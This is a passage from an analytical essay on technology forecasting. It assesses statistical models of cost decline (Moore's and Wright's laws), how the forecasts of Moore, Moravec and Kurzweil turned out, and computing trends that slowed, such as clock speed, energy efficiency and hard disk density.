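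[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²)

For long records and horizons, this is close to A × (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 best matched the errors. It multiplies A by about 1.9, which accounts for the missing factor of two.

It is less clear what θ represents. When Farmer and Lafond estimated it separately for each technology and discarded the implausible results, the average was only 0.27. Averaging prices over each calendar year would produce almost exactly that value even if the underlying shocks were independent, and many of their series consist of yearly averages. Something else has to explain the gap between 0.27 and 0.63. Occasional lasting changes in the trend, or structural breaks, would explain it, because they make long forecasts miss by more than year-to-year noise would suggest. If so, θ is partly an allowance for structural breaks, and its value depends on how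 often they occurred in these 53 records.

### A forecast for the transistor

The record for transistors covers 38 years, which gives 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, an average fall in cost of 39 percent a year. The volatility is 0.24, so the cost fell by between 23 and 52 percent in about two years out of three.

The median forecast for ten years ahead is e^(−0.50 × 10), or 1/148 of today's cost. With independent shocks, A is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.24 × √12.7, or 0.86. For 37 changes, a 95 percent range extends 2.03 standard deviations either way, which is 1.73 in logarithms, or a factor of about 5.7. The transistor should therefore cost between 1/840 and 1/26 of what it costs today.

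The median forecast for 20 years ahead is about 1/22,000 of today's cost, with a range of a factor of about 15 either way. Both ranges are wider if shocks are correlated or the technology is more volatile. DRAM, the standard memory chip, has a drift of −0.45, almost the same as the transistor's, but a higher volatility of 0.38.

| Share of each shock carried over (θ) | Transistor, 10 years | Transistor, 20 years | DRAM, 10 years | DRAM, 20 years |
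|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 15 | 16 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 7.9 | 26 | 27 | 175 |
| 0.63 | 10 | 39 | 41 | 350 |

*Half-width of the 95 percent range, as a factor either way, calculated from Farmer and Lafond's formulas and estimates.*

These ranges are wide, but the predicted change is much larger. Even at the pessimistic end of the widest range for transistors, the cost falls more than 500-fold in 20 years. The forecasts are therefore clear enough to show whether computing will be drastically cheaper, but they help very little with setting a budget for a particular year.

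The uncertainty looks more manageable when expressed in years. With a 39 percent fall each year, a factor of 5.7 is about three and a half years of progress, and a factor of 39 is a little over seven.

The transistor is also a favourable example because its improvement was unusually steady. Across the 53 technologies, volatility rises with the speed of improvement, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.40 for a technology that improves as fast as the transistor. The transistor's actual volatility is 0.24. The industry roadmaps may have helped keep it steady, and a successor technology might not have them.

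Much of the precision comes from the length of the record. A forecaster with the same estimates of drift and volatility but only five past changes would have a 20-year range extending a factor of about 780 in either direction, even if shocks were independent. The 1950 forecaster who used only the years since the war was in roughly that position, so luck also contributed a good deal to that forecast's accuracy.

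Longer records help when they come from the same process that will produce the future. In the hindcasts, errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 changes, as they should if a technology's drift stays constant, and Farmer and Lafond recommend using the longest window available. But a forecaster in 1950 who followed this advice would have included decades of nearly flat costs from before electronics. Because the 53 trends in the hindcasts were mostly unbroken, forecasters cannot learn from them how to recognise when the underlying process has changed.

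### Why Moore's and Wright's laws forecast alike

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, applied the same treatment to Wright's law. They used 51 of the 53 technologies and replaced the steady drift with one that depends on production:

change in log cost = −w × (change in log cumulative production) + shock

Forecasts from Wright's law were slightly better than those from Moore's law at the longest horizons, where there were few cases. Otherwise the two sets of forecasts usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is a weak result for Wright's law, because its forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

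Devendra Sahal had explained the similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate m, then cost automatically follows Wright's law with

w = m/g

For transistors, cost fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.498 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.582, which implies a w of 0.856. Lafond and colleagues estimated w directly at 0.849. When production grows steadily, Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast, the first as a function of time and the second as a function of cumulative production, and their error formulas are also the same.

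This can happen even when production is not very steady, because adding up many years of output smooths out the fluctuations. If annual production grows by about 10 percent a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates only about 22 percent as much as the growth of annual production. Large swings would show whether costs fall faster when production accelerates, but most of the data varies too little to tell.

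The fitted numbers can be very misleading, as in the case of American milk. Lafond and colleagues estimate that performance improves sixfold with each doubling of all the milk ever produced. But cumulative production grows by only 0.7 percent a year, so a doubling takes about a century. The exponent is large because it is the ratio of one slow trend to an even slower one, so it is not evidence that producing more milk would transform dairy farming.

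Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes. If the growth rate of cumulative transistor production halved, Moore's law would still predict a 148-fold fall in cost over ten years, while Wright's would predict only a 12-fold fall. A forecaster who expects demand for chips to level off or surge therefore has to choose between the laws, and the hindcasts do not show which one is right.

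Manufacturers may learn to cut costs as they produce more, but lower prices also raise sales, which would produce the same correlation between production and cost. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established how much of the relationship is causal, and they cite work by Christopher Magee and others in which costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Governments that subsidise a technology to make it cheaper are relying on production to lower costs. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025), a review of a decade of this research at Oxford, cites a study that treats the Second World War as a natural experiment, since wartime demand raised production for reasons unrelated to cost.

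Wright's law also needs a forecast of production, which S-curve methods for adoption can provide. Wagenvoort and colleagues gave a 16-fold range for solar power in 2050. If cumulative module production varied by the same factor, solar's exponent w of 0.38 would imply about a threefold range in cost. An error in forecasting demand therefore produces a much smaller error in forecast cost, at least when w is small. For transistors, with w near 0.85, the same range would imply a tenfold range in cost.

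Neither law gives a starting point for an unknown technology. A device that nobody has made has no price to extend, no estimate of w and no cumulative production. A forecaster could count all the calculations that people have ever bought, on any machine, but that assumes experience with silicon will carry over to its successor. If the forecaster counted only the new device, cumulative production would double very rapidly from a tiny base, and the forecast would depend almost entirely on a guess about the device's first price.

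The research programme is nonetheless moving towards newer technologies. INET Oxford, where Lafond works, plans to study how quickly AI tools spread and improve, as well as the energy transition, and to publish the results through Our World in Data.

### Which technologies got into the test

Farmer and Lafond decided which technologies had improved by looking at each complete record, including the years they then forecast. They excluded 13, including crude oil, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. A technology that improved for ten years and then lost all its gains would probably have been excluded too, but a forecaster working at the end of those ten years could not have known to exclude it.

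To check their results, Farmer and Lafond repeatedly discarded a random half of the technologies, and the pattern of errors held. This rules out a few odd cases as the cause. But all the technologies had passed the same filter, so the check cannot detect a bias that the filter creates.

Even among these selected technologies, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. A fairer sample might show a larger bias. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a 2021 comparison on six energy technologies in which forecasts from Moore's law, Wright's law and surveyed experts all underestimated how fast costs would fall. The direction of the bias seems to depend on the technologies and the period.

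The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the series have only 10 to 20 observations, and the longest ones supply most of the forecasts. Going by the series lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, milk alone accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast. They supply 121 such forecasts, 54 of them for milk and 25 for transistors and memory chips. These forecasts overlap heavily, because two made a year apart for the same technology share 19 years of outcomes. Farmer and Lafond report that weighting each technology equally makes no qualitative difference, but the 20-year forecasts still come from only nine technologies.

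Units also change. A transistor on a modern chip is a different product from one soldered onto a board, and a 1970 television is hardly comparable with a 1950 one. Farmer and Lafond argue that such flaws in the data add noise, so cleaner data should improve forecasts. This is probably true for televisions, but for computing, the earlier comparison of benchmarks suggests that changing the unit can also change the trend itself.

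### Do the measured errors already include breaks?

A sudden change in trend can make any extrapolation wrong. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear structural breaks. Their model has no term for these breaks, but the measured errors include the forecasts that missed because of them. Farmer and Lafond judge that breaks are not "so large and so common" that they defeat forecasting.

This is a good answer for ordinary breaks in a trend. Frequent or very large breaks would have produced more extreme errors than the model predicts, and Farmer and Lafond found little sign of that. But records of 10 or 20 years contain little evidence about events that happen once or twice a century, such as the arrival of electronic computing. A forecaster who considers such an event possible has to allow for it separately.

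The slowdown and recovery in Nordhaus's record of computing costs provide a rough check on the model. Extending the 1975–1985 trend would have put costs for 1995 about 190 times too high. With ten past changes, the transistor's volatility and θ = 0.63, the model's 95 percent range is only a factor of about 25 in either direction, and a miss this large should happen in about one forecast in 200. With the memory chip's volatility, it should happen in slightly fewer than one in 20. The miss suggests that error bars estimated from a single component are too narrow for computing as a whole. It doesn't refute the model, because Nordhaus's varied sample of machines was probably noisier than the transistor or memory chip series.

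The tests provide the least evidence about what happens when one underlying technology replaces another. The four hardware series follow transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes, and none of them begins with an older device that did the same job. A hindcast on the transistor series therefore doesn't test whether a method could predict the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, or from silicon to something else.

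DNA sequencing is the clearest exception among the 53. Its record measures a function, the cost of reading a genome. Around 2008 the large sequencing centres switched to new machines that worked on different principles, and costs then fell much faster. Costs were already falling before the switch, so a forecaster would have been right about the direction. But sequencing has by far the highest volatility in the data, 0.83, and only 12 past changes on record. As a result, its ten-year forecast range extends by a factor of about 2,500 in either direction even if shocks are independent, compared with a factor of 5.7 for the transistor.

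## How published technology forecasts turned out

Published forecasts are a stricter test of whether forecasting works in practice than hindcasts, which are run by researchers who already know the outcome. Forecasters have to choose a quantity, a method and a date without that knowledge. Their record is also harder to interpret, because most of them made their predictions in words instead of numbers.

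### How to score an old forecast

To score a published forecast, a judge has to split the text into separate statements, decide what each one means and when it was supposed to come true, and compare it with what happened. According to Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, when a group called Arb scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally filled in an average time horizon.

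A high score does not necessarily indicate skill. Dan Luu scored well-known futurists and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, largely because Caplan made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Luu could not score Microsoft's early leaders because their time frames were too vague, although he found their vision of the future uncannily accurate.

Forecasters also tend to grade their own forecasts generously. On the blog Hinesight, a futurist recalls that he and his colleagues rated theirs about 67 percent accurate. He was pleased until he reread a study in which an outside panel rated a famous set of forecasts less than 50 percent accurate.

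*Kurzweil Takes on His Critics* (King, 2011) reproduces a passage in which Kurzweil complains that critics pick out his few errors and ignore the rest. He has a point, but admirers can pick out successful forecasts just as easily. Scoring every forecast in a document, or a random sample of them, avoids both problems.

### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965, Moore forecast that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. The largest chip of 1975 had 32,000 by his own count and 16,000 by Tuomi's, so he was too high by a factor of two or four, which is one or two years' growth at the rate he assumed. Either is a modest error in a forecast of a thousandfold increase. However, the comparison understates his error, because his forecast was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, which was presumably smaller than the most complex chip anyone could make.

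In 1975 Gordon Moore expected the doubling time for transistors per chip to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Intel's 8086 processor had 29,000 transistors in 1978 and its 486 had 1.2 million in 1989, a doubling about every two years. Extending that rate to 2022 would have predicted a chip with about 122 billion transistors. Nvidia's 2022 H100 has 80 billion, so the prediction would have been too high by a factor of 1.5 after 44 years. Some of that precision is luck, since the H100 is a much larger chip and a different type of processor. The industry was also working to Moore's schedule for much of the period.

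Moore's 1965 article also predicted home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. All of them arrived, but he gave no dates, so these predictions could hardly have been proved wrong.

### Forecasts that Moore's law would end

Early warnings that chips were close to their limits were too pessimistic. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a transistor's channel could not be much shorter than a quarter of a micron, but manufacturers were making shorter ones by the end of the 1990s. In 1999 a group that included Bell Labs researchers pointed out that, if transistors kept shrinking at the same pace, their insulating layer of silicon dioxide would be about five atoms thick by 2012, close to the thickness at which it would stop insulating. The calculation was sound for silicon dioxide, but in 2007 Intel switched to an insulator based on hafnium,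 and chips kept improving past 2012.

Forecasts made after 2000 for the end of Moore's law cluster around 2020. Kurzweil wrote in a 2001 essay that it would end by 2019. Moore said in 2005 that a fundamental limit was 10 to 20 years away. In 2012 the physicist Michio Kaku expected a collapse in about ten years, and in 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then at the US defence research agency DARPA, chose 2020 or perhaps 2022.

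It is hard to say whether these later forecasts failed, because the answer depends on whether Moore's law means that transistor counts rise or that they double every two years. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 consists of two pieces of silicon, each with 104 billion transistors, 30 percent more than the H100 had two years earlier. Counts were therefore still rising in 2024, but the comparison suggests that they were no longer doubling every two years.

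These are also only the forecasts people remember. Nobody seems to have drawn a random sample of predictions about the end of Moore's law, and people repeat the failed ones because they are funny. The examples show that an argument from the limits of one material can fail when engineers change the material, but not how often such arguments fail.

### Moravec's dates for brain-scale hardware

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

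Both forecast dates were too late. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a cluster of Apple computers that ran at just over 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $5 million. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that could do about 11 trillion. The card and a modest computer to run it cost well under $1,000 in 1988 money, so a personal computer this powerful arrived about 13 years earlier than forecast.

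By 1998 Moravec had raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain to 100 trillion instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 money, does roughly 105 trillion operations a second, but only when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Moravec's estimate was in general-purpose instructions, and ordinary processors at that price are still far below it.

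Moravec's forecast is a fairly good example of how a functional forecast should work. Graphics processors, which manufacturers developed mainly for video games, met his targets for personal computers, and he did not need to foresee them. His dates covered only hardware, not whether anyone could write software to match the brain.

### Kurzweil on quantities

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made a similar but much more demanding forecast. He expected that by 2019 a machine costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. Future and Cosmos' *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares this with an expensive Apple iMac Pro, which reached 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold, although those figures give about 1,800-fold.

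That is too harsh, because an iMac was poor value for raw calculation and Kurzweil was counting the simple calculations of a neural network, which need little precision. In late 2018 Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti cost about $1,200 and could do roughly 110 trillion low-precision operations a second. A machine with four of these cards, and $1,200 left for the other parts, would have done about 440 trillion operations a second, making it 45 times too slow rather than 1,800 times.

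Converting the shortfalls to years makes the dispute look smaller. Kurzweil's own later figures imply that price-performance doubled every 16 months after 2005. At that rate, a 45-fold shortfall is about seven years of progress and an 1,800-fold shortfall is about 14. He was too optimistic by either measure, as he was in his 2001 formula, which overstated the gain between 2005 and 2023 about 20-fold. The trend continued as he said it would, but it did not accelerate as he expected.

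### Kurzweil on products and social effects

The same book made predictions about products and daily life in 2009, and Kurzweil counted 147 of them in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. In the passage that King quotes, he rates 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that he often cites. In 2017 he made a slightly stronger claim, telling Fortune (2017) that 78 percent were correct "exactly to the year". He named self-driving cars as the miss.

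Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI predictions, organised an independent test of Kurzweil's predictions (*Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, 2013). He split them into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the list in a different random order. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments on a five-point scale from true to false. Armstrong gave the predictions two extra years, until 2011, to come true. He told the volunteers not to mark a prediction down for being trivial, but also not to give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

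A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, received nearly the same instructions but chose which statements to judge. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 34 assessors for the predictions about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results.

| Judges | Target year | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
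|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | About 65% |

*The remainder were partially correct in Kurzweil's count and undecidable in the others.*

Judges' success rates for the same book and the same year range from 30 to 86 percent, partly because the judges divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. In the discussion under Armstrong's results, a volunteer reports marking the first half false and the second half true, which gives half marks to a forecast whose only interesting part failed. Kurzweil's own scoring also changed with how the text was divided, and an earlier count gave him 102 out of 108, or 94 percent.

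The rest is mostly disagreement about words such as "routinely" and "common", and Kurzweil is not a neutral judge of what he meant. Armstrong's rules seem to me a fairer test of usefulness, because a reader in 1999 had only the text.

 The statements also overlap heavily, so 172 of them are much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts would be.

Some readers suggest that Kurzweil predicted the right events, but about a decade too early. This is hard to test because most of his predictions stay true once they come true, so his score should rise with time even if he had picked the dates at random.

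Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were more accurate on some social questions than on specific technologies. All the assessors rejected five statements, each about virtual reality or simulated presence, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images. Kurzweil also expected three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be a common form of computing circuit by then, but silicon still dominated. The two predictions with the best scores were about society and depended little on the price of computing. They were that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption.

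His economic forecast was wrong. The New Atlantis quotes his prediction that progress in computing would bring continued economic expansion by 2009, with prices falling in nearly every sector. The United States spent the first half of that year in a deep recession.

### What the systematic reviews found

Reviews that cover many forecasters are less affected by one person's habits. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) revisits a list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute had called very likely by 2000. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tests which features of a forecast are associated with accuracy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) scores predictions from the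 1990s about ground warfare in 2020.

| Review | Sample | Years ahead | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | 33 | Average rating of "okay" or better from eight judges | About 45%; about 80% in computing and communications |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology events | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the forecast horizon, early or late | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology events | 11 or more | Same | 14% |
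| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements | About 20–30 | Working system somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76%; 87% for information technologies, 65% for physical ones |

Albright's judges rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one), and a forecast passed if its average was 2 or lower. This rule is strict, since a forecast rated 2 by seven judges and 3 ("not yet") by the eighth would average 2.125 and fail. Vague wording also led the judges to disagree about some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

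Even with some allowance for that, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers whether they meant something weaker. He notes that they called a separate list of 25 innovations "less likely" and offered even-money bets on those, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of five to one, or 83 percent, so they must have thought the main 100 innovations even more probable.

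The 80 percent for computing and communications rests on few cases. Albright sorted the list into nine fields, so an average field had about 11 forecasts. If nine out of 11 came true, the underlying success rate could plausibly lie between about 52 and 95 percent. The economist John Kay noticed the same contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He argues that someone in 1966 who extended past progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

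Fye and colleagues examined nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), a related 2012 study for the US Department of Defense found that quantitative trend methods predicted timing better than opinion did. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, but they could not explain why from their data. Events were as likely to happen earlier than forecast as later.

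Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent at long horizons could come from the scoring. If someone in 1996 predicted a weapon for 2020 and a working version appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as entirely true, because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because their rule allows a 24-year forecast a margin of about seven years either side. The 14 percent is therefore more relevant to anyone who needs to know when a technology will arrive.

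Other choices raised the military score. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and all ten assessors were senior US Army civilians. When the assessors disagreed, the researchers usually took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to the most knowledgeable experts. Opposing predictions in the sample, for instance that electromagnetic guns would and would not be in use, lowered the score because at least one prediction in each pair could not get full marks.

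Kott and Perconti's most useful result is that forecasts about sensing, communications, command and cyber warfare were more accurate than those about weapons, protection and vehicles. In the first group, 36 of 38 statements were at least half right, compared with 30 of 43 in the second. If the statements were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times. With a stricter threshold, the counts are 32 and 27, and the gap would arise by chance about once in 30 times. But they did not count the technologies that nobody predicted, which matter most to a forecaster worried about an unknown successor to silicon. They call this omission perhaps a far more profound limitation than any problem with the assessors.

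### Experts against formulas

Unlike those reviews, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares people with formulas on the same question, the future costs of energy technologies. It took the cost ranges that experts had given in surveys, generated ranges from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws using only earlier data, and checked both against costs in 2019.

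Formulas predicted technology costs better than experts did, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, which reports interviews with the researchers. The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. The experts were also more confident, giving narrower ranges than the formulas for 2030.

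Forecasts of battery prices show how large such errors can be. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. According to the paper, these forecasts pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024.

Forecasters of computing costs should also expect overconfidence, which is common among experts in many subjects and which *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports for technology forecasts generally. They should not assume that their errors will run in the same direction as those in the energy forecasts. Energy costs fell unusually fast in those years, probably because of policies and market changes that affected several technologies together, and Kurzweil's errors on computing ran the other way. Six related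 technologies are also a small sample. If the two methods were equally good and the cases independent, one or the other would still do better in at least five of the six about one time in five.

The comparison also covered only technologies with a cost history, over at most ten years. Without that history, a formula has no data to extend, and experts may be the only source. They seem to do better when asked about the technology itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that can be used once a technology has a design. Experts rate how complex the design is and how much customisation it needs, and analysts convert the ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. When the method was tested on wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100 percent of actual costs.

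### Did quantities do better than implementations?

The individual forecasts tended to be more accurate about numerical trends than about specific technologies. Moore's growth rates and Moravec's hardware dates held up well, while Kurzweil's nanotube circuits did not arrive. But Moore correctly expected silicon to remain the basic material, and Kurzweil's number for 2019 was far too high.

Albright's explanation for the success of the computing forecasts also supports forecasting quantities. Kott and Perconti quote him as suggesting that steady gains in capability and falling costs were already apparent in 1967 and made accurate long-term forecasts possible. The best-rated item on the Kahn and Wiener list fits this explanation. It predicted cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", which named a function and left the implementation open. But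 human hibernation and cheap missile defence are also functions, and they were among the four worst-rated items. Neither had a record of steady improvement to extend. Naming a function seems to help only when the function already has such a record.

None of the reviews separated forecasts of quantities from forecasts of implementations, so the higher scores for information technology could reflect the field rather than the type of forecast. The quantity forecasts scored here come from three people and concern closely related trends in one industry. A researcher would need about 40 independent forecasts of each type, scored by the same rules, to reliably distinguish an 80 percent success rate from a 50 percent one.

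## Computing trends that slowed, and the limits ahead

The good record of computing forecasts depends heavily on which trend the forecaster chose. Four trends that once looked about as dependable as transistor counts have slowed or stopped: processor clock speed, the energy efficiency of computing, hard disk density and the cost of a transistor.

### Clock speed

For about 30 years, chips became faster mainly because transistors became smaller. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same number, k. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), each transistor then switches k times faster, and k² times as many fit in the same area. The energy of a switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by k³. The power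 used per unit of area changes by a factor of

k² (transistors) × k (switches per second) × 1/k³ (energy per switch) = 1

Under Dennard scaling, with k at its usual value of 1.4, each generation of chips had twice as many transistors as the last, and they ran 1.4 times faster without making the chip hotter.

Clock speeds rose faster than this because designers also split each instruction into shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s and 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. That roughly quadrupled clock speeds, but designers could not keep shortening the steps indefinitely, since each step has to do some work.

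Forecasters extended the combined trend. AnandTech quotes a claim from Intel's 2002 developer forum that its design could reach "the 10 GHz space", and Semiconductor Engineering describes predictions from the same year that speeds would reach 30 GHz by 2010. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) relayed reports that Intel had abandoned a 4 GHz Pentium. A month later, in November 2004, Intel reached 3.8 GHz. Twenty years after that, its fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

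Engineers nearly stopped lowering supply voltages because of leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is supposed to be off. Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires also lowering the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on, and leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops. Leakage was negligible when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but three more generations of full scaling would have lowered them to about 290 millivolts and raised each transistor's leakage more than 10,000-fold. With voltages nearly constant, each generation cut the energy of a switch by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.7. A full chip at the higher speed would therefore have used twice the power of its predecessor, and air cooling can handle only about 130 watts.

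Some engineers anticipated the slowdown. An article in ACM Queue, written when the Pentium 4 ran at 3.2 GHz, warned that leakage would force voltage reductions to slow or stop. But the industry's 2005 roadmap still projected that clock speeds would rise 17 percent a year through 2022, and only the 2007 edition cut this to about 8 percent. Physical reasoning predicted the slowdown better than extrapolating the trend did, though only shortly before it happened.

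Predictions based on how the industry had overcome past power problems would also have been wrong. Naffziger (2006), in a talk to chip designers, recalled that the industry had escaped earlier power problems by changing the type of circuit, from bipolar to NMOS and then to CMOS, which uses hardly any power except when it switches. When CMOS ran into power problems of its own, no replacement was ready, and it is still the basis of nearly all processors. This is a clear counterexample to the argument that a stalled technology will lead to its own successor.

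### Calculations per kilowatt-hour

Energy efficiency is a functional measure, and its record spans several kinds of device. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) found that the number of calculations a computer performs per kilowatt-hour at full load doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. This trend became known as Koomey's law. Efficiency doubled every 1.35 years among vacuum-tube machines and rose even faster during the change to transistors, so this is one of the clearest cases of a trend continuing through a change of technology.

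In *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time*, an earlier version of the study, Koomey, Berard and colleagues expected the trend to continue for "at least the next five to ten years". But it had already slowed. In *Electronic Design* in 2016, Jonathan Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chipmaker AMD put the doubling time since 2000 at about 2.6 years. A single line fitted to 63 years of data had hidden the change, because the slow years made up only about a seventh of the record. Extending that line ten years from 2009 gives an 83-fold gain, compared with 14-fold at the slower rate.

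Koomey and colleagues had taken some confidence from the physicist Richard Feynman's 1985 estimate that computers could become 100 billion times more efficient. They calculated that engineers had since achieved a factor of about 40,000, which left room for a further improvement of more than two million times. Progress slowed despite that room, so a distant limit does not ensure that progress will keep its pace.

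Koomey and Naffziger also proposed a new measure, efficiency in typical use, which counts the electricity a computer uses while idle. Most computers run at full output only 1 or 2 percent of the time, so better sleep modes save a lot of electricity. For AMD's laptop chips, efficiency by this measure doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, close to the old rate. Koomey and Naffziger acknowledge that this can't last, because once idle power approaches zero, further gains again depend on efficiency at full load.

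Supercomputers have improved slightly faster than the 2.6-year rate. Prieto, Prieto and colleagues (2024) found in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency* that the maximum energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023.

### Hard disks and a late successor

Scientific American's *Kryder's Law* reported in 2005 that disk density had risen from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to 100 billion, which works out to a doubling about every 1.9 years. The article called the 18-month doubling of processor speed a snail's pace by comparison, but disks had outpaced processors only during the recent surge, after competitors had pushed IBM to improve faster.

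In 2009 Mark Kryder, formerly of Seagate, projected that at 40 percent annual growth, a small two-platter drive would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020. The Register (2014) dismissed the forecast, reporting that platters for such drives then held 500 to 667 gigabytes. Starting from 500 gigabytes per platter, capacity would have had to grow about 85 percent a year to reach the projection. The drives of 2020 held about 2 terabytes, a twentieth of what Kryder had projected.

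DSHR's Blog (2016), which follows the economics of digital storage, dates the slowdown to 2010, before the floods in Thailand that many people blamed for high disk prices. By 2014, storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. The gap would be about that large if prices had stayed flat for four years while the trend fell 39 percent a year.

Hard disk density stalled because heat can flip very small magnetic grains. Smaller bits therefore need a more stable material, which an ordinary recording head cannot write on. Engineers knew two possible solutions, warming the spot with a laser or assisting the head with microwaves. DSHR's Blog (2020) noted that density had been flat for about four years and that neither method had reached the volume market. Seagate did not launch 30-terabyte drives with lasers until 2024, by which time the industry had waited more than a decade for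 a successor to ordinary recording, despite knowing the candidates.

Flash memory took over in portable devices, although Scientific American had expected small disks to replace it in phones and cameras. Forecasters would have reached different conclusions depending on the function they chose to track, because flash successfully replaced earlier storage in pocket devices while the cheapest way to keep a petabyte stalled for a long time.

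### The cost of a transistor

The cost per transistor equals the cost of a finished wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process doubles transistor density but makes the wafer 80 percent more expensive, each transistor becomes only 10 percent cheaper. Wafers became much more expensive in the 2010s because manufacturers had to print some layers in several passes and later needed machines that cost more than $100 million each.

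Researchers disagree about whether and when the cost per transistor stopped falling. Milind Shah of Google presented figures in 2023 showing no fall since the 28-nanometre generation of about 2012. Intel told investors in the mid-2010s that its costs were still falling. Neither side published the underlying accounts.

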